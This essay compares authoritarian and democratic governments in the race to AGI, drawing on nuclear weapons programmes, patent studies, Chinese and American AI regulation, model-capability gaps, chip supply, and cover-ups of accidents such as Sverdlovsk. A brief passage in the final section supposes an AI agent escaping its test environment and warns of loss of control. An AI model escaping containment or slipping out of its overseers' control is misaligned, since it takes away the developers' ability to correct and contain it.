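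Money doesn't explain the pattern. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) reports that the countries that built a bomb had an average income per head of $3,773 when they started, against $5,520 for those that failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't explain it well either, because its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began.

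Iraq is the main example. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge of a weapons project. According to Hymans (2012), *Botching the Bomb*, the scientists at first worked with enthusiasm. Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. He asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised it in one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Kamel also abruptly dropped the programme's existing method of enriching uranium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

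The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq's and Libya's nuclear weapons programmes using archives and interviews, doubts that interference was the main problem. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks, she writes that the rulers left scientists to run both programmes most of the time, but couldn't tell what they were doing. In 1985, Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. Libya was worse off because Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of its research reactor, and scientists often didn't turn up for work. The government had so few scientists that it couldn't dismiss them.

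Both rulers had weakened their own institutions to protect themselves from rivals. Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state and Gaddafi dismantled the Libyan one. She also cites research finding that personalist dictators like these are more likely than others to seek the bomb and less likely to get it. The failure rate after 1970 is therefore a poor guide to authoritarian governments in general, because the worst-organised ones were the most likely to try.

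Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans disagree about how close Iraq came to a bomb. She thinks it would probably have had one by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait in 1990. She credits Kamel with some of the progress, because he ignored Saddam's ban on seeking help abroad. Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed from within. At a 2017 seminar summarised by the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer also argued that neither ruler had made the bomb his top priority. If so, a lack of interest explains part of what looks like incompetence.

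Other reviewers in the roundtable question Hymans's reading of the evidence. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Jafar himself insisted on unproven equipment and kept his teams from sharing information. Iraq also built missiles and chemical weapons under Saddam. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index Hymans uses to measure the quality of state institutions, yet it was the fastest of all. Hymans replies that the index is crude and that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people can overcome.

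Whichever of them is right, personal rule and a weak state slowed these projects, and a dictatorship with a competent bureaucracy may have neither problem.

### The fast dictatorships

The Soviet Union under Stalin was the second-fastest country to build a nuclear bomb, so political freedom is not a strict requirement for big science. Hymans quotes the historian David Holloway, who found that the physicists' autonomy "was not destroyed by the creation of the nuclear project". But in August 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, the regime outlawed mainstream genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin supported. No court or free press could correct this mistake, and Soviet biology took decades to recover.

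This argument risks being circular, because a historian can usually find some autonomy in a Soviet project that succeeded and some interference in one that failed. Fuhrmann makes a related objection, that the Soviet case fits Hymans's claim about respecting scientists but not his claim about which states will do so. Hymans answers that Soviet communism was bureaucratic enough to resemble a western European state, and so was good at large scientific projects.

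Espionage also helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. Holloway has estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. That would have taken it six or seven years, about as long as Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project. The regime chose to copy partly because it feared failure. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own but didn't test it until 1951.

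The Soviet Union helped China develop its atomic bomb. Under a 1957 agreement, it trained Chinese specialists and supplied designs and equipment, including those for China's uranium enrichment plant. It also promised a sample bomb, but in 1959 it refused to provide it, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers. China finished the work alone and tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its original target, after a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

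Hymans gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the general who ran the project and protected the experts from political campaigns. "As a manager, I am a servant," he liked to say. After Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, officials sent leading scientists and engineers to work on pig farms, which crippled China's nuclear submarine project. If the bomb had been finished on schedule rather than early, its project would probably have been crippled too. Kampani draws the less comforting lesson that political interference need not stop a bomb project, since he sees more of it in Mao's than in Saddam's, and Mao's succeeded.

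Foreign help doesn't always work. Libya bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to several countries. Inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Hymans concludes that outside help greatly benefits well-run projects but does much less for badly run ones.

Situational Awareness describes a scenario in which China steals an American AI system and then races ahead with it. The Soviet case shows that a competent follower can use stolen work to shorten a lead. A copied model would also need less assembly than centrifuge parts, although the thief would need enough computing power to run it. But the United States still built the first bomb, and the Soviet Union caught up by copying it. Neither the speed of the theft nor the skill of the Soviet physicists depended on skipping precautions that the Americans had taken.

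### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The fastest project, the Manhattan Project, was run by a democracy that had suspended most of its usual oversight. The Roosevelt administration hid the cost, about $2 billion, in the military budget, and until early 1944 hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. When a Senate committee on war spending began asking about the project's new plants in 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked its chairman, Harry Truman, not to investigate them, and Truman agreed. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

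The government spent heavily to save time. It pursued both enriched uranium and plutonium without knowing which would work, and finished the two at almost the same time. Fuhrmann thinks the urgency of a world war is essential to explaining this pace. So a democracy could command resources and keep secrets in the way people associate with dictatorships, at least in wartime.

The Manhattan Project kept some of the benefits of accountability. Officials knew that Congress would eventually learn about the project, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war effort at home, warned Roosevelt to expect relentless investigation if it failed. The army wanted to stop the scientists from sharing their work, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, held regular meetings where they could discuss each other's problems. In Iraq, Jafar kept his scientists from having such discussions.

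The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in late 1938. In 1943, the US Army created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied advance through Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind. He concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

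The following April, the mission found an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942. German officials had decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb, because they thought it would come too late to affect the war, so Germany was out of the race for most of the Manhattan Project.

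The news didn't stop the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the bomb had other purposes, including the war with Japan. This history is a reason to be cautious about the assumption, central to the case for racing to AGI, that somebody else is already building it. It doesn't prove that American officials were wrong to start, because in 1942 they had no reliable way of finding out what Germany had decided.

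Goudsmit later blamed the German failure on dictatorship, which he thought had corrupted science and bred complacency. Some historians have since put more weight on the 1942 decision, which was reasonable for a country that expected a short war and had little industry to spare. Nazi rule did its clearest damage by driving out talented scientists, some of whom went on to work for Germany's enemies. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, worked out in 1940 that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons of nearly pure uranium-235. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post in Germany because his mother was Jewish, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

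### Democracy and patents

There are few bomb projects to study, so economists have looked for a broader pattern in patents. Democracies have more patents, but they are also richer on average. In an LSE blog's comparison of countries' innovation scores, democracies did better, although China and Vietnam scored well above what their economic size would predict.

Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, tried to separate cause from correlation using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. They compared how patenting changed in countries that became democratic with how it changed elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no direct positive effect of democracy on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

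Later studies disagree. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) examined patent and trademark applications in 132 countries from 1980 to 2017 and concluded that democracy does promote innovation. *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?* (Seo and Lee, 2024) criticised both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues. Seo and Lee argue that Gao and colleagues used a statistical model poorly suited to patent counts, and that Wang and colleagues included applications by foreigners, who may file in a country only because they want to sell there.

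Seo and Lee's study covers 101 countries from 1997 to 2018 and counts patents granted in the United States, so that every country faces the same standard. In their simplest model, democracies have about 90% more patents than non-democracies with similar income, population, trade and research spending. But when they compare each country only with itself over time, the difference shrinks to about 6%. Most of the apparent advantage therefore comes from other lasting differences between countries. The 6% estimate is based entirely on countries that switched between democracy and non-democracy. The United States was a democracy throughout the period and China never was, so the estimate is weak evidence about the present contest.

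Yoon and colleagues studied 121 countries from 2000 to 2010 and estimate that if an autocracy became a democracy, greater press freedom would indirectly raise its patenting by about 5.9%. Censorship makes it harder for innovators to find and combine ideas. Yet they estimate that the total effect of the same change, including this benefit, would be roughly 29% fewer patents, although this result falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Their evidence supports the free flow of information more than it supports elections, and a dictatorship could in principle give its engineers access to information that it censors for other citizens.

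These studies show no consistent advantage for either kind of government. They also measure something different from winning a race. Patent counts add up thousands of mostly small inventions across a whole economy, while the first AGI might come from one company with a few thousand employees.

### Unrest and facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial-recognition AI under China's authoritarian government. It matched records of political unrest with government purchases, using 9,267 incidents and nearly 3 million procurement contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts went on to innovate more.

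Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) help to explain why in a companion study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. They compared police contracts that gave firms access to a lot of surveillance video with contracts that gave them little. Firms with the data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software. Video that a firm obtains through police work can also help it build products for shops or banks. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), they add that a surveillance state's demand may distort innovation and take resources from other uses.

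This is good evidence that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but it isn't evidence that dictatorships innovate faster than democracies, because it compares places and firms within China. The working-paper version of *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues) sets two conditions for the cycle: the technology must strengthen the ruler, and the ruler's demand must lead to innovation beyond the uses that benefit him directly.

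Facial recognition meets both conditions unusually well. The police are a large customer with clear requirements, and they own a scarce input, video of people in public places. Frontier models are more awkward for a censor because they can discuss forbidden subjects. Police video is of limited help in training them, and their developers are short of chips and skilled researchers. The first condition could still be met if rulers used more capable models to read everyone's messages or command robotic police. But that demand would speed up frontier research only if it brought developers something they lacked, such as money or computing power.

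### From state projects to private companies

Bomb projects had one customer, the state, which also supplied the money and chose the managers. Frontier AI has come mostly from companies that compete for investors, staff and users. Engineers whose manager sets impossible deadlines can leave for a rival company, an option Obeidi's team in Iraq did not have. Competition between companies can protect a dictatorship from some of the failures that Hymans describes, as long as the government leaves the companies alone. The state's power to command also matters less, since private investors can supply enormous sums without it.

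The nuclear cases are least informative about the rules that American deregulators want to remove. A company building a data centre in peacetime needs permits and can face lawsuits. The Manhattan Project largely escaped such constraints because it was secret and took place during a war, so comparing it with the Soviet project doesn't show how much these constraints slow a democracy down. The patent studies don't show this either, because they measure political systems as a whole and can't isolate the effect of an environmental review or a safety test.

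The atomic bomb project also had a clearer goal than AGI development does. By 1942, physicists understood in outline how a bomb would work, and most of the remaining effort went into producing the material and designing the device. Nobody knows whether current methods will lead to AGI or, if not, what changes they would need. Central command is more useful for carrying out a known plan than for choosing between uncertain ones, unless the state is rich enough to try several at once, as the United States was in the 1940s.

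The history would become more relevant if governments took charge of AI development, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme might encourage. Politicians in either country could then set deadlines and choose managers. The Manhattan Project was fast partly because politicians mostly left technical decisions to scientists, and they might not do so again.

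## Is China's AI development less constrained than America's, and is it faster?

China regulates public chatbots more tightly than America does. A company must register a chatbot with the Chinese government before offering it to the public there, while in America it can launch one without registering. But the Chinese rules are mainly about what the public may read, and they place few limits on how a developer trains a model or uses it internally.

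### Chinese rules

The most important rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies put into force in August 2023. Before launching a public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people, as any general chatbot can, a provider must complete a security assessment and register. Providers must also use lawful training data and respect copyright and privacy. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under these measures, a company could train an AGI and use it for its own research without telling the regulator.

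A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of individual rights. The developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. The standard mentions self-replication and help with biological weapons as long-term concerns, but they aren't among the 31 risks, so a developer can pass without testing for them.

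Registration delayed the first Chinese chatbots. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until the end of August. The process has since become routine, and by March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and improving the monitoring of risks, but doesn't set a test that a model must pass. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Those standards could cover training, which the current rules mostly don't regulate.

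### American rules

Congress has passed no law that requires developers to test or register frontier models, so the main American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but developers don't need the state's permission to release a model.

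New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Some politicians in Washington want to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Developers also risk lawsuits. Families and state governments have sued OpenAI over harms they blame on its products, and the prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful even where no statute applies.

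| Rule | In force | When it applies | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Before public release, with some duties on training data | Political and other unlawful content |
| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | When a service produces or spreads content | Deception |
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | No specific stage | Support for AI and general oversight |
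| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Before and after release, and during internal use | Catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Before and after release | Catastrophic risks |
| American liability law | Long established | After someone is harmed | Injury and loss |

Neither country requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run. In a race to AGI, California's SB 53 arguably reaches further than China's measures, because a developer might use an AGI internally for months to build a better one. SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of such internal use, while the Chinese measures exempt it. But writing reports takes a few employees' time and doesn't stop the research, so these laws are unlikely to determine which country is ahead.

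### Precautions and party control

Chinese developers seem less constrained by voluntary precautions. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. Anthropic competes with these companies, and a developer may test a model without publishing the results.

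Even if Chinese developers skipped testing altogether, they might not save much time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Skipping tests of that length would save days, but Chinese developers are months behind. Carelessness can also slow a developer down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

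China's leaders are less politically accountable than America's, because no opposition party, independent court or free press can make them explain their decisions about AI. They also have a great deal of power over companies. Many private firms have Communist Party committees, and the state holds small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of some technology companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

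Officials can use this power to hurry a developer, but they can also slow it down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of the American company Nvidia. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model was late. This is a milder case of the political interference that Hymans blames for failed bomb projects.

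### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

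In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, software engineering and hacking. The makers of two of these benchmarks had kept the questions private, so developers couldn't have trained on them.

Two months later a Beijing company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week after the release, British and American government testers reported that it was behind the best models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models managed to run their own code on the target for 20 of the 41 on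 average, and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched or exceeded its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to when its weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No open-weight model beat it in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date, so China leads by about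 three months among open-weight models.

*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot had launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Counting from the launch would reduce Raschka's lag from 64 days to 53.

### Why the estimates differ

Raschka's estimate and another by Epoch AI compare open-weight with proprietary models, rather than strictly comparing countries. The latter puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so the results are similar, but the method misses any better Chinese model whose weights haven't been released.

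Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task would take a person. It puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, but finds that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, although a small change in either trend would shift that date considerably.

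The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, which may partly explain why CAISI's figure is higher than Raschka's. The gap also depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for open models, compared with 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

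The gap is also hard to measure because companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that one can measure the gap from the release of the American model just above it, from the release of the one just below it, or by fitting smooth curves to both countries' scores. The first method, which Raschka uses, tends to make the gap look too short, and the second tends to make it look too long.

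The scores are uncertain too. Epoch scores Alibaba's best model of July 2025 at 145.3, with a range from 141.9 to 148.4. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8. The Chinese model may therefore have been several months behind o3 or slightly better.

All these methods date a model from its release, which hides some of the American lead. When a developer holds a model back to test it or limit misuse, its rivals look closer than they are. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training than American ones do, the true gap is larger than the published one.

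The best Chinese models seem to be about two to eight months behind the best American models on the market, and further behind those that American companies haven't released. Summaries that call the two countries nearly equal often use a different measure. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7%, but a small difference in scores can take months to close.

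### Chips and money

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1, and Parrack puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. The gap between individual companies is smaller. According to Parrack, a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so researchers can't run them all at once.

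Huawei can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch also finds that the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, and that the weakness of each chip will matter more by 2028. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's median estimate.

The people who run Chinese laboratories mostly name the same problem, a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He gave Chinese companies a less than 20% chance of overtaking the leading American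 ones within three to five years. Laboratory heads have an interest in asking for more chips, but Lin also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic about Alibaba's prospects.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of Liang's talk to investors in July 2026, in which he said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 from Nvidia. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for running a finished model, but estimates that for training a frontier model, one of Nvidia's best chips does the work of eight to ten from Huawei. A final training run for a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips and about five days on the same number of Nvidia's. The final run might use a fifth or less of a project's compute, because developers first have to test designs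 and data on smaller models.

A shortage of chips mainly limits how many ideas a Chinese laboratory can test in a year. It doesn't make a frontier model impossible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a very large model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham considers this technically feasible, although the model is weaker than the leading ones.

Chinese AI companies are also short of money by American standards. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Z.ai's total revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI (2026). *Interconnects' My bets on open models, mid-2026 (2026)* calls the long-term prospects of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". A company with little revenue has trouble paying for larger training runs even if it can get the chips.

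### Is China racing to AGI?

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Liang has called it DeepSeek's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was the company's main goal. But this doesn't mean the Chinese government is racing to build it. Beijing's best-known AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is about adoption. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public services. That priority makes more sense for a government that expects AI to be an important general technology, like electricity, than for one that expects the first AGI to settle the balance of power within a few years.

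In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI or superintelligence. He thinks American companies and policymakers have promoted the idea of a race, partly as an argument against regulation. He also warns that the race may become real, because Beijing could respond to an American sprint by starting its own.

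Others think Beijing is racing to build AGI, or will be soon. Anthropic says the Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and points to the tens of billions of dollars the party has put into AI and chips. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue that China is pursuing AGI partly by routes that Americans overlook, such as robots and AI modelled on the brain. China can also pursue both wide adoption and AGI, since adoption would give Chinese developers revenue and data that they could use to build AGI.

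This evidence shows that Beijing wants to lead in AI, which is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. The dispute is about whether it would give up other goals to reach AGI first, and its handling of chips is a better guide to that than its speeches. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government in a short race would want all the computing power it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about ending its dependence on American suppliers, which brings benefits only over many years. The evidence is modest, because the chip was much weaker than Nvidia's best.

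A real sprint would probably involve pooling chips, which an unaccountable government might do faster than a democracy. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China starts concentrating its compute in a single national project in 2026, and so stays only three to six months behind America, which has five times as much compute in total. So far, Chinese companies seem to be training rival models on separate clusters. Pooling would also be difficult, because Chinese chipmakers use incompatible software and networks, and Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model on several makers' chips. Even if pooling worked, a project with all of China's compute would have about a tenth of the world's total, compared with about 15% for Google alone in AI Futures Project's older figures.

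At the end of 2026, there is stronger evidence that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones than that the Chinese state has entered a race to AGI. The government could still decide to enter one, and a secret project might go unnoticed for a while.

### Which constraint explains the gap?

A shortage of resources, especially compute, explains the Chinese lag better than any other constraint. Chinese developers publish fewer signs of precaution than American ones and work under a government that answers to almost nobody, yet they are behind. China's release rules may have delayed some products, but they don't stop a company from training a better model. TIME attributes the American lead to talent as well as chips, and American companies also had a head start.

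The United States has seven to nine times as much compute, so its lead of only a few months is harder to explain. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese ability into what developers achieve with domestic talent, data and chips, and what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. The second part is probably the best evidence from the present contest that fewer constraints bring speed, because a developer that can ignore American export laws and American companies' terms of access does move faster than one that obeys them.

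But distillation helps a follower much more than a leader, because it needs a stronger model to copy. It also can't explain all of the progress. Moonshot says Kimi K3's improvement came from its own changes to the model's design, and 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

The answer could change if China had enough chips. China can build power stations quickly, and one analyst told TIME that energy is the input "where the U.S. is least competitive". If both countries had equal access to chips, slow American permitting could decide who is ahead. The less constrained state would then be faster, but for reasons that have little to do with AI safety rules.

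## Does unaccountable government make accidents and loss of control more likely?

A country that is behind in AI can still cause a disaster with it. The claim that unaccountable government makes AI more dangerous is partly about what happens inside a laboratory when something goes wrong. The usual argument is that people who answer to nobody have less reason to prevent accidents and more opportunity to hide them.

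### How a mistake becomes a disaster

The argument is that if superiors punish bad news, an engineer who notices a fault keeps quiet, as Mahdi Obeidi did about Iraq's first centrifuge. Nobody independent can inspect or stop the work. If an accident follows, officials hide its cause, so other teams repeat the mistake. Neighbours and foreign governments find out too late to protect themselves.

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is an especially good example of a repeated mistake. Three years earlier, engineers testing a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania had found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. The designers knew about this but didn't correct it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers concluded in 1992 that the operators at Chernobyl apparently didn't know about it when they pressed the emergency shutdown button.

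AI developers may also get small warnings before a large failure. An AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, might escape a test environment without doing much harm. Developers who hear about it can build stronger barriers before anyone trains a more capable successor. If the first developer hides the incident, its rivals must discover the problem themselves.

A dictator has as much reason as anyone to prevent loss of control, because an AI that obeys nobody doesn't obey him either. He can also shut down a project overnight, without a lawsuit or a vote. But he may not be told that he needs to. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state went on taking grain from starving villages. The economist Amartya Sen contrasted this with India, where he thought elections and a free press had prevented famine since independence.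 Sen also pointed out that Indian democracy had done much less about everyday malnutrition, which killed many people without making news. Accountability may work best against harms that voters can already see, and a loss of control over AI might not become visible until it is too late to correct.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats the usual account, in which workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. This account comes largely from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States. He was not at the plant when the leak happened. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66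 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The truth would have exposed both the accident and the Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had ratified. The treaty had been in force since 1975 and prohibited all offensive work with biological agents, as *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* points out. Later genetic work on victims' tissue, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, is consistent with claims that the plant released a weapons strain that Soviet scientists had first isolated from a rodent in the 1950s.

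The cover story held up for years. The American government challenged it in 1980, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, still found it plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. Only after the Soviet Union collapsed could he investigate on site, and from 1992 his team interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the working day. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19. Weather records showed that the wind blew along this strip on 2 April, and livestock had died in villages on the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat wouldn't produce that pattern. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues identified 77 cases and 66 deaths, and estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores.

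Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, supplied autopsy samples and notes that they had hidden from the KGB. These showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

Sverdlovsk strongly supports the claim that outsiders learn about accidents late. A Russian leader admitted the military's responsibility only after 13 years and the fall of the Soviet government. The case gives less support to the claim that secrecy causes accidents, since people everywhere make mistakes like forgetting a filter. The authorities also tried to protect the city's residents by giving out antibiotics and offering a vaccine to about 59,000 people, most of whom took it.

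Accountability would probably have made the most difference before the leak. A free press or an independent inspector might have exposed the plant for breaking the treaty, whether or not its filters were working. After the leak, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan and continued the programme for more than a decade.

### Death ceilings in China

A single disaster can't show how often officials hide smaller ones. In 2004, China's central government began setting each province annual limits on several kinds of accidental death, including deaths at work. Officials whose province exceeded its "death ceiling" could lose their chance of promotion.

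In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the ceilings with the deaths that provinces reported. Far fewer totals fell just above a ceiling than just below it. Honest reporting should have produced roughly equal numbers on each side, so the gap suggests that officials altered the figures.

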